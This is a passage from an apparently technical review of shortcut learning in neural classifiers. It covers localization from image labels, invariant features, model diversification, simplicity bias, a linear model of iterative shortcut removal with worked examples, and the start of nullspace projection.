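
p(duck given an object patch) / p(duck given a background patch) ≥ 1

for every pairing of an object patch with a background patch. The least telling part of the duck must predict the label at least as well as the most telling part of the background. If it does, the threshold can go between the two. If it doesn't, any threshold low enough to include that part of the duck also includes some background.

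Some invented counts show how this can fail.

| Patch | Number in duck images | Number in other images | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 190 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Water | 600 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Feet | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 180 | 420 | 0.30 |

No threshold marks only the head and feet. A threshold of 0.9 marks only the head, 0.7 adds the water, and 0.4 marks the head, water and feet.

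An erasing loop would do no better. It would erase the head first, then the water, then the feet, because erasing one kind of patch doesn't change the counts for the others. Stopping after one, two or three rounds gives the same three masks as the three thresholds, so no stopping rule can produce the whole duck and nothing else.

Choe and colleagues attribute the problem to duck photographs that show more water than feet, but rarity alone isn't enough to cause it. If feet like these appeared only in duck photographs, the probability of "duck" given the feet would be 1, however few there were. The feet score badly in the example because other birds have similar ones. The lemma also applies only to methods that score patches by class probability, as class activation maps roughly do. A method with a saliency detector might find the feet, but it would be using information about objects that doesn't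 come from the labels.

An extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), suggests changing the data instead, either by collecting more photographs with visible feet or by adding images of water without ducks. In the example, another 800 water patches from duckless images would lower the probability for water to 600/1,600, or 0.375, and a threshold of 0.45 would then work. But choosing to add those images requires already knowing that the water isn't part of the duck.

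### Where the published gains came from

Between 2016 and 2019, the best reported localisation accuracy from image labels rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of 200 bird species. These gains seem to conflict with the lemma. Choe and colleagues tested whether they would remain if every method had the same amount of information about object locations.

They compared the plain class activation map with five later methods:

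- **Hide-and-seek** hides random squares of the training images.
- **ACoL** erases one classifier's strongest region before a second classifier sees the features.
- **Self-produced guidance** trains the network on rough object and background masks made from its own maps.
- **Attention-based dropout** erases the strongest region during some training steps, without a second classifier.
- **CutMix** pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

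They ran all six on three network architectures (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50) and three datasets (ImageNet, the birds, and 100 classes from OpenImages). They ran 30 trials of each combination with randomly chosen settings, such as the erasing threshold, which took about 9,000 GPU hours in total. They picked the best trial using a small set of images with boxes or masks, between 5 and 25 per class, and scored it on other images. For ImageNet and the birds, the score was the percentage of images where the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half. For OpenImages, it was average precision over pixels.

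There were also two baselines, one that guessed a blob in the centre of every image and a network trained directly on the small set of boxes or masks. The table gives averages over the three architectures and shows the five later methods as differences from the plain map.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average | Average in the extended study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain activation map | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
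| Hide-and-seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Self-produced guidance | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Attention-based dropout | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Trained on the boxes or masks | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

None of the later methods improved the average by more than 0.2 points. The extended study's results are even less favourable, and probably more reliable. The original study scored each network at the point in training where it did best on the labelled images. That point often came early, while scores were still fluctuating, so the best score was partly luck. The extended study scored networks at the end of training instead, and also changed some of the metrics.

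The network trained directly on the boxes or masks beat the plain map by 11.9 points on average. Much of that lead comes from the bird dataset, where a thousand labelled examples all show roughly the same shape. The lead was 9.6 points on OpenImages and only 2.8 on ImageNet. Still, the other methods used the same labelled images to choose their settings, so a few boxes or masks were more useful for training than for tuning.

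Without location labels, the erasing methods would have been hard to use. On the birds, 43% of ACoL's runs failed to converge. The scores of the rest had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so getting a good result depended on knowing which settings to keep. Across all the methods, about two thirds of the random settings scored worse on the birds than the blob in the centre did.

Location labels had helped in the original papers too. According to Choe and colleagues, several of these papers compared settings by their scores on test images, which have boxes marking the objects. Hide-and-seek chose a threshold by looking at a few results, which also requires someone who can see where the object is.

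The usual way of drawing boxes also favoured methods that spread the map. Many papers drew the box around everything above 0.2 times the map's maximum. Suppose a plain map gives a duck's head 1.0, its body 0.15 and the lake 0.05, and erasing raises the body to 0.3 and the lake to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the box covers only the head before erasing and the whole duck after it. But the plain map would have produced the same whole-duck box with a threshold of 0.1. The published scores also required the predicted class to be right, and ACoL raised classification accuracy by 2.3 points on average in the extended study, so some of its apparent improvement in locating objects may have come from better classification.

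In their re-evaluation, Choe and colleagues didn't rerun Wei and colleagues' method, which erases in separate rounds, or test segmentation on PASCAL VOC, so the gains there may be real.

### One dataset, two possible causes

The duck lemma concerns regions of an image, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for features of any kind in *ZIN*. They call a feature invariant, or stable, if its relation to the label is the same in every data source, and they treat the direct causes of the label as the stable features. A shortcut's relation to the label varies between sources.

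Suppose a dataset of coloured digits combines two batches of equal size, and nobody recorded which batch each image came from. The label is 0 or 1, and the digit's shape and colour each match the label most of the time. The table shows two ways such a dataset could have been made.

| | Match in batch 1 (%) | Match in batch 2 (%) | Match overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |
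| Case A: colour | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Case B: shape | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Case B: colour | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Shape is the stable feature in case A and colour in case B, but once the batches are mixed, the two cases produce the same data. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. More images wouldn't distinguish the cases, because every proportion that could be estimated from them is the same in both.

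A loop that suppresses the strongest feature would remove colour in both cases, because colour matches the label more often. That would be right in case A but wrong in case B, where colour is the intended feature.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested existing methods on images where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the batches | Accuracy when shape is stable (%) | Accuracy when colour is stable (%) |
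|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the stable feature alone | – | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Every method without batch labels failed on one of the two datasets. EIIL did well only when shape was stable. It assumes that its first model has learned the shortcut, just as a shortcut-removal loop assumes that the strongest feature is the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that support the same classifier in every batch, so it could use the match rate for colour, which changed from 80% to 90% between batches in one dataset and stayed at 85% in the other.

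Their general theorem extends the example to any mixed dataset of this kind. One can always construct a different set of stable features, including at least part of the original shortcut, that would have produced the same data. The alternative need not be plausible, so the theorem rules out a guarantee that methods will succeed but doesn't show that they will usually fail.

The missing information can be easy to get. Lin and colleagues' method uses a variable that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns to use this variable to sort the examples into groups, seeking the grouping across which the relation between features and label varies most. It then penalises features whose relation to the label varies between groups. They report results comparable to those of invariant risk minimisation with the true batches.

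Even known batches may not be enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the shortcut behaves the same way in every batch, the stable feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one setting they analyse, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference between batches, so doubling the difference cuts the number to a quarter. X-rays from two very different hospitals could therefore be more useful than X-rays from ten similar ones. The paper also includes cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but no fast algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as assumed. These are worst cases, and real photographs may be easier.

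### Training models that disagree

Sometimes very little information beyond the training labels is enough to identify the intended feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training images in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model might learn to recognize the animals and another the ground, and both would fit the labels perfectly. Labeling a single photograph of a cow in the desert would show which model to keep.

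Using that label requires having both models first, but training the same network repeatedly tends to produce the same model. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues showed this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) with images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a photograph of an object. Each block alone predicted the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks from different random starting points, and all 32 used only the handwritten digit.

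Teney and colleagues then trained many classifiers together, with a penalty whenever two of them had similar input gradients. Ross and colleagues' "find another explanation" uses a related principle but trains its models one after another. With 96 classifiers, the best one for each block reached 84.7% on the house numbers, 71.7% on the clothing and 61.7% on the photographs, where chance is 50%. Networks trained on data in which only that block predicted the label reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. Teney and colleagues accept that the labels can't identify the right classifier, but argue that the extra information can wait until after training, when it is needed only to choose one model from a collection.

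The method closest to the suppression loop is D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022). It trains an ordinary model first, then a second one that has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled images. For two classes, 0 and 1, the second model's loss is

L = (1/N) × [Σ classification loss on labelled images + α × Σ A(x) on unlabelled images]

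A(x) = −log[p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)]

Here N is the number of labelled images, α sets the strength of the second term, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for image x. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose the first model uses the ground and gives a cow on sand a 90% probability of being a camel. If the second model does the same, the chance that they disagree is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and A is 1.71. If the second model instead gives "cow" 90%, the chance rises to 0.82 and A falls to 0.20. The second model still has to classify cows on grass correctly, so using the animal is a good way to satisfy both terms, and nobody has to locate or erase the sand.

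Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on ten coloured digits, where colour and shape predicted the label equally well in training and colour was random in testing. Accuracy rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is weaker and the ordinary model already reached 86.0%, accuracy rose only to 88.7%.

The method can also introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images look different from the labelled ones, the second model can keep using the ground and reverse its answer whenever an image looks unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another feature.

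Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several classifiers on top of one shared network and makes their answers on unlabelled images statistically independent, so that one classifier's answer doesn't help predict another's. This avoids rewarding classifiers for giving exactly opposite answers. A person then labels the images on which the classifiers disagree most, 16 by default, and the method keeps the classifier that gets the most right.

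They tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had a matching background. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two ordinary networks reached 34.8%, and using the same selection step to choose between them gave 36.0%. The selection labels therefore helped little until the models differed. Their version of Teney and colleagues' method reached only 33.4%, but it used two models, far fewer than Teney and colleagues recommend. Zaazou and Thomas have since passed 90% on training data of this kind.

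DivDis had more help than the one bit of information supplied by choosing between its two classifiers. Its unlabelled images came from the validation set, where some birds appear on the wrong backgrounds. Without such images, the classifiers would have had no examples on which to disagree. Someone therefore had to collect images in which the shortcut fails, even if nobody labelled them or named the shortcut.

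It is less clear how well this works outside small benchmarks. On Biased Activity Recognition, Teney and colleagues' penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%, but they used the test labels to pick that classifier. Yunis reports that a method that worked on paired digits and photographs did not work on harder tasks, and that similar losses didn't appear to help language models.

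### Preferences built into the network

Labels may not need to identify the intended feature, because a network's architecture and pretraining also bias it towards some of the features that fit its training data. If these biases favour animals over backgrounds, the network can learn to recognise the animal even when the labels fit both. Lin and colleagues partly agree, since they credit such biases for the success of earlier methods on the usual benchmarks. Such biases would also explain why Bach and colleagues' two horse classifiers relied on different features of the same photographs.

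The size of the effect supports this reply. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran DivDis and D-BAT with different architectures and kinds of pretraining in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Replacing the best combination with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects. Training more than two models might have made up for a poor choice, but it did not meaningfully improve the results.

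But a useful preference is information from outside the training labels. A network pretrained on ImageNet, for example, has learned from more than a million images in which people named the main object, so it isn't surprising if it prefers objects to backgrounds. That makes the reply a version of the third view. The reply does suggest that the extra information is often already there, because many tasks depend on the kind of feature that pretraining favours. Lin and colleagues' dataset with colour as the stable feature is a fair counterexample in principle, but few people need to classify images of digits by colour instead of shape.

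Teney and colleagues point out that a preference for some features over others that helps on some tasks must hurt on others. They leave open how much this matters for the tasks people care about. Benoit and colleagues found that it can matter even within a single task. They kept the training images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple fully connected network learned the intended feature, while a ResNet-18, a small image network, did no better than guessing. With another set, the results were reversed.

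## Which feature takes over after each removal

The three views differ on which feature a retrained model relies on after a loop suppresses its strongest one: the intended feature, another shortcut, or either one, depending on information the labels don't contain. Testing them requires knowing why a network learns some features before others and what changes when the first one is suppressed.

### Equally reliable cues

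Networks learn features in a definite order even when all are equally reliable. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly. In one set, the images show simple shapes, and colour, scale, shape and orientation always change together from class to class. After training, they tested the network on images where the cues point to different classes, so its answers showed which cue it used.

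With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33% when any other cue does. A fully connected network and a vision transformer both had about these scores. A small ResNet also relied mostly on colour, but made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. The order hardly varied over ten runs with different initial weights.

They then rebuilt the training set so that colour no longer predicted the label. Scale took over, and the ranking of the other cues didn't change. On photographs of faces, networks used ethnicity more than gender and gender more than age. When ethnicity stopped being predictive, gender took over. Each experiment ran one round of the loop, and both times the next cue in the ranking took over. To get the first network to use shape, the designers would have had to remove colour and then scale.

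The ranking follows how complex each cue is. Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity by looking for the smallest network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. They argue that many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. In line with this, when they disturbed the weights of networks that used shape, scale or orientation and retrained them, the networks shifted towards using colour.

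Simplicity bias predicts this ordering, which is a problem for the loop when the intended feature is complex. A bird's anatomy is harder to learn than the colour of water, so the loop may have to remove every simpler shortcut before the model relies on the anatomy.

### How a strong shortcut holds back other features

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can also stop a network from learning the intended feature at all. Each input in the proof is a list of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in almost every example.

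The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence, so they contribute almost nothing to further training, and the network stops learning the rule about the first two entries. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label and 0% where it predicts the wrong one. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the intended rule if the shortcut weren't there.

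Removing the shortcut in this setting would let the network learn the intended rule, as the first view predicts. But the setting has only one shortcut. If there were a second simple one, the network would presumably learn it next, and it would hold back the intended rule in the same way.

The proof also assumes that examples with a misleading shortcut become vanishingly rare. When LaBonte and Muthukumar made them more common in simulations, the network did learn the intended rule later, though it never fully unlearned the shortcut. Separate groups of neurons handled the rule and the shortcut.

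A feature's strength, as well as its simplicity, affects how early a model learns it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the shortcut develops faster early in training if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the intended feature's strength, where α is how often the shortcut matches the label. If they match 95% of the time, (2α − 1) is 0.9, so the shortcut develops faster unless the intended feature is at least 90% as strong as the shortcut.

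The training algorithm can also change the order in which features take over. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. On images of digits with one misleading pixel, gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

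### How more data changes the order

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the order by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N images to a person who already has the images. They can send a rule for predicting the labels, plus whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost is

bits to describe the rule + N × bits of correction per label

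A network, on this account, learns the rule with the lowest total. Here is an invented example with three rules.

| Rule | Description (bits) | Correction per label (bits) | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 10,000 images | Total for 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Bird | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 201,000 |
| Bird and photographers' habits | 20,000 | 0.1 | 20,100 | 21,000 | 120,000 |

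The network relies on the background with 1,000 images, the bird with 10,000, and the third rule with a million. The third rule would fail on pictures by new photographers. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to the intended feature and then to a complex shortcut.

Marty and colleagues found that small networks trained to tell whether a digit was below five could switch from a shortcut to the intended feature, or from the intended feature to another shortcut. In one experiment, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always did. The networks used colour when they had few examples and the digit when they had more. In the other experiment, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time, but a column of pixels at the edge of the image showed which of two sources the image came from. The source and the colour together gave the label exactly, but a network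 had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit when they had an intermediate amount of data and switched to the patterns when they had a lot.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings, but the networks had only two hidden layers. The theory also treats each rule as using a separate set of features, while the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture in between.

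On this account, randomising the background makes it useless for predicting labels, so the model switches to another rule. With little data, that is probably another simple shortcut. With a lot of data, it is whichever remaining rule predicts best, which is not guaranteed to be the intended one.

### A linear model of shortcut removal

None of this work predicts which images a classifier will get wrong after a particular removal. Alavi derives such predictions for a simple linear model that omits complexity and allows features to differ in reliability.

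Each input has one intended feature and several shortcuts, and each of these points to one of two labels. Each points to the right label with a fixed probability u, independently of the others. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature a weight that depends only on this probability. Alavi calls the result the feature's salience:

s = log(u / (1 − u))

A feature's salience is the log-odds that the feature is right, using natural logarithms. Salience is 0 for a feature that is right half the time, 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 2.94 for one that is right 95% of the time.

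To remove a shortcut, one randomises it in every training input, which brings its weight to zero. The set of shortcuts that the available edits can remove is called the coverage. For an input on which the intended feature is right, the margin is then

M = (salience of the intended feature) + (saliences of remaining shortcuts that are right) − (saliences of remaining shortcuts that mislead)

The classifier is correct if M is positive and wrong otherwise.

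In this model, removing one shortcut doesn't change the weights of the others. Predictions on some images still get worse because the removed shortcut had been offsetting a misleading one. This may also explain part of the widening gaps on UrbanCars.

The same rule holds when every feature is perfectly reliable during training. Log-odds would then be infinite, but gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the widest margin, so a feature's salience becomes the square of its magnitude. This case is closer to Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, with magnitude in place of simplicity.

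### A worked example

Suppose the intended feature is right 95% of the time, and shortcuts A, B and C are right 98%, 90% and 80% of the time. The intended feature's salience is 2.94, and the shortcuts' saliences are 3.89, 2.20 and 1.39. The table gives the margins for five kinds of image, calculated from unrounded values.

| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing removed | A removed | A and B removed |
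|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.42 | 6.53 | 4.33 |
| A | 2.64 | 6.53 | 4.33 |
| A and C | −0.14 | 3.76 | 1.56 |
| B and C | 3.25 | −0.64 | 1.56 |
| A, B and C | −4.53 | −0.64 | 1.56 |

Where B and C mislead, the classifier starts out correct because A and the intended feature outweigh them. Removing A lowers the margin by 3.89, from 3.25 to −0.64. Removing B as well raises it to 1.56. In general, removing a shortcut that favored the correct answer makes a correct classification wrong exactly when the margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience.

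The worst group can't get worse in this way, because every remaining shortcut there favors the wrong answer, so removing one raises the group's margin. Here the margin rises from −4.53 to −0.64 to 1.56. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, though it can stay at zero, as it does here after the first removal.

The model gets every group right once the intended feature's salience exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcuts' saliences, so not every shortcut has to be removed. After A and B are removed, the intended feature's salience of 2.94 exceeds C's 1.39, so C can stay. Removing A and C would also be enough, but removing any one shortcut would not. Removing the shortcuts with the largest saliences first always meets the condition in the fewest removals.

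Removing A and B makes the model more robust but less accurate on images like those in training. In this example, accuracy on such images falls from 99.3% to 96.7% after A is removed, and to 95.0% after B is removed too. Someone who measured only this accuracy would conclude that both removals made the model worse.

### A loop that removes whatever is strongest

Alavi's procedure also works in order of salience, but it has a list of candidate edits and a check on what they change. A loop that had neither and just removed the feature the classifier relied on most would remove A first in the example. The intended feature would then be the strongest one left, at 2.94 against 2.20 for B, so the loop would remove it in round two. Alavi doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from the model.

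Stopping sooner doesn't help. After one round, B and C together still outweigh the intended feature, by 3.58 to 2.94. After two rounds, only B and C are left, and the classifier is wrong whenever both indicate the wrong class. No number of rounds produces a classifier that gets every group right, because that would require removing two shortcuts, and the loop removes the intended feature after removing only one.

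The loop is safer when the intended feature is weak. If that feature were right only 75% of the time, its salience would be 1.10, and the loop would remove all three shortcuts before reaching it. Stopping at that point would give the right classifier. But someone has to know when to stop, and Lin and colleagues proved that you can't tell from the training data which feature in the ranking is the intended one.

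### Edits that change the intended feature

Alavi's procedure therefore needs a validator, a person or program that checks whether an edit left the intended feature intact. Validators make mistakes, and one might accept an edit that replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird".

If a share δ of the accepted edits is bad in this way, the intended feature's reliability during training falls from p to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. Every group still comes out right as long as the log-odds of this lower figure exceed the sum of the remaining shortcuts' saliences. In the example, the classifier can tolerate bad edits up to these limits:

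| Shortcuts removed | Shortcut left | Tolerable share of bad edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | B | 5.6 |
| A and B | C | 16.7 |
| A, B and C | None | 50.0 |

Either pair of removals is enough with a perfect validator, but leaving C in place allows three times as many mistakes as leaving B.

When features are perfectly reliable, a single bad edit can ruin the classifier. Suppose a watermark always matches the label in training and nobody has removed it. A bad edit puts a landbird into a picture that has the label "waterbird" and the waterbird watermark. To fit that picture, the classifier has to follow the watermark and ignore the bird. It will then misclassify every real landbird that has the waterbird watermark. In a simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 training points brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier tolerated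 up to five bad edits, and with a penalty ten times as strong, up to 30.

### Stopping rules that end too early

Alavi compares the procedure's stopping rule, which is based on changes in the logit, with one that takes less computation and stops when no remaining edit changes any prediction. In the worked example, the second rule would correctly stop the procedure after A and B, while the first would let it go on to remove C.

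The rule that tests one shortcut at a time can fail badly when shortcuts back each other up. Suppose the intended feature has a salience of 1 and two perfectly reliable shortcuts have 0.8 each. An ordinary image, in which all three agree, has a margin of 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers the margin to 1, so the prediction stays the same and the rule stops before removing anything. But reversing both lowers the margin to −0.6, which makes the prediction wrong.

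Alavi saw this happen in images with eight planted shortcuts. The rule based on changed predictions found nothing to remove in three of five runs. The rule based on logits found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy reached 71.2%.

Alavi's guarantee limits the error a finished classifier can make on edited images, but it covers only one edit at a time. In one simulation, reversing one shortcut gave an error rate of 32.5%, reversing the other gave 28.0%, and reversing both gave 100%.

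### Four shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs

To test the theory on deep networks, Alavi added four shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a coloured border and faint stripes. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch scored 99.2% on similar test images and 0.0% in the worst group. Alavi then trained networks with every possible combination of the four shortcuts removed.

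| Shortcuts removed | Average worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 70.9 |

Nearly all the gain came from the last removal, so someone who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the method didn't work. In the linear model, this happens because one remaining shortcut is enough to outweigh the animal. The animal alone supports only about 73% accuracy, a salience of about 1, while a shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94.

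The removals also had to be thorough. When Alavi randomised all four shortcuts in only half of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 40.3%.

Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes went in the direction the theory predicted. In groups where the removed shortcut had pointed to the correct label and another shortcut still pointed to a wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

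Alavi expected accuracy to stay the same in groups where no remaining shortcut was misleading, but it fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly at the last removal. The shortcuts had been helping the model correctly classify images in which the animal was hard to recognise. Alavi also expected accuracy to drop sharply once validator errors passed a threshold, but with all four shortcuts removed, worst-group accuracy declined gradually, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of edits were bad.

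In one of the five runs of the full procedure, the stripes clearly took over as a new shortcut. The first network hardly used them, and randomising them moved its logit by only 0.08. After Alavi removed the patch, the border and the tint and retrained, the same edit moved the logit by 2.97. The linear model doesn't predict this, because removing a feature from it leaves the other weights in the same proportions. The result looks more like the process LaBonte and Muthukumar describe, in which strong shortcuts hold back a weaker feature until they are removed. Real networks evidently lose the support of the removed shortcut and sometimes also pick up a new one.

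The same runs support the inference about a loop that removes whatever feature is strongest. Alavi deliberately included one bad candidate edit, which swaps a cat for a dog or vice versa but keeps the label. After all four shortcuts were removed, this edit still changed the logit by 1.3 to 2.5, while irrelevant edits changed it by at most 0.33. The animal would have been removed next, but an audit prevented this by rechecking 50 of the edits that the validator had accepted. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy was 60.8% instead of 71.3%.

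In all five runs, even in the first round, swapping the animal moved the logit more than changing at least one of the real shortcuts did. This is weaker evidence, because the swap changes most of the picture and the network's predictions didn't follow the animal at all in that round.

In an experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi also tested whether removing some would protect the model against the rest. Removing four made it more vulnerable to the other four, and average accuracy on images where only those four were misleading fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

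### Two shortcuts on Waterbirds

The results were better on the version of Waterbirds with a watermark, where removing both shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%, compared with 89.6% for the best method that uses group labels. Unlike with the cats and dogs, a single removal already helped a lot. Removing just the watermark gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.8%, though it lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading.

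The procedure flagged three edits in its first round: changing the background, changing the watermark and swapping the bird. It discarded the bird swap because all 50 examples in the audit were bad. Without the audit, it kept the bird swap, and worst-group accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 85.6%.

Alavi overestimated the tolerance for bad edits, predicting 10% with only the background removed and 50% with both shortcuts removed. With only the background removed, a bad-edit rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The predictions were based on the assumption that the two classes were equally common, but only 21% of the birds are waterbirds. Correcting for this gives tolerances of 3% and 21%, which match the results, but Alavi made the correction after seeing them.

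Whether the intended feature can take over also depends on whether the network has learned it. Alavi retrained only the last layer, which can reweight existing features but can't create new ones. This reached 95.7% on Waterbirds with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but only 19.0% on the cats and dogs with a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network already had features for birds, while the other had never learned to represent the animals because the shortcuts were enough to fit its training data.

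A network can also represent a feature that does not affect its predictions. In earlier work on images that pair a digit with a photograph, networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. Yunis found that the leading components of such networks still respond to the photograph.

### Finding and making the edits automatically

The edits in these experiments were exact because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. Ordinary photographs require finding the shortcuts and then producing the edits, and Alavi automated both steps. A vision-language model describes the images a classifier gets wrong and those it is most confident about, and a language model uses the differences to suggest possible shortcuts. An image generator then adds or removes each one. In one run on Waterbirds, this method identified the watermark only in the second round, after the background had been removed.

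The table shows worst-group accuracy with exact edits and with generated edits. Spawrious is a dataset of dog breeds whose surroundings change between training and testing. It has two versions.

| Dataset | Standard training (%) | Exact edits (%) | Generated edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 98.2 | 78.9 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
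| CelebA | 44.8 | – | 42.8 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | – | 46.5 |

Generated edits helped on five of the six, but much less than exact edits did where both were available. The image generator was the weak point. On the bird and car datasets, it damaged the bird or car in at most 0.3% of the edited training images, but it changed the type of background in only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits.

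Naming the shortcuts was easier. Alavi predicted that the procedure would identify the true shortcuts on at least four of five datasets. It did so on two when Alavi counted only exact keywords, and on four when Alavi also counted plurals.

A shortcut can be hard to separate from the intended feature, as in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour. In the first run, the procedure correctly identified "a man" as a possible shortcut, but the audit rejected the edit because it also changed the person's hair colour or identity in 11 of 33 pictures. That left beards and sports stadiums, and removing those made the classifier worse. In the other two runs, no edit passed the audit.

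Alavi also tested a version without a list of suspected shortcuts. An adversary network could make any edit that changed the classifier's prediction, as long as CLIP still recognised the animal. This is close to a loop that removes whatever matters most to the classifier. On the cat and dog images, the adversary covered 70% to 99% of the picture with a pattern that hid the animal, and most of these edits passed the CLIP check. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 0.0%. With a perfect validator in place of CLIP, the adversary found almost no edits that were both acceptable and useful.

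On text, the automated search for shortcuts did no better than rewriting without a search. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the test, HANS, targets classifiers that predict yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Standard training scored 59.0%. The search raised this to 62.8%, but nearly all the shortcuts it confirmed were stylistic, and it never proposed word overlap. Applying twelve kinds of rewriting evenly, with no search, gave 64.7%. A method given the overlap shortcut in advance reached 69.8%.

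## Whether suppression removes the feature and spares the intended one

Features are harder to separate in a trained network than in the images that Alavi assembled from separate parts. The network represents an image or a sentence as a list of numbers, called activations, and each number can carry information about several features at once. The loop works only if every removal is complete and leaves the intended feature usable, and research on activations shows that doing both is hard.

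### Projecting a feature out of the activations

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a chosen feature, such as gender, from a network's activations. This line of research calls such a feature a concept. Someone has to name the concept and label examples of it, because INLP doesn't search for whatever the model relies on most.

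1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Take the probe's weights, w, as the direction that encodes the concept.
3. Subtract each input's component along w.
4. Train a new probe on the result and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

For a concept with two values, step 3 replaces the activations x with

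Px = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

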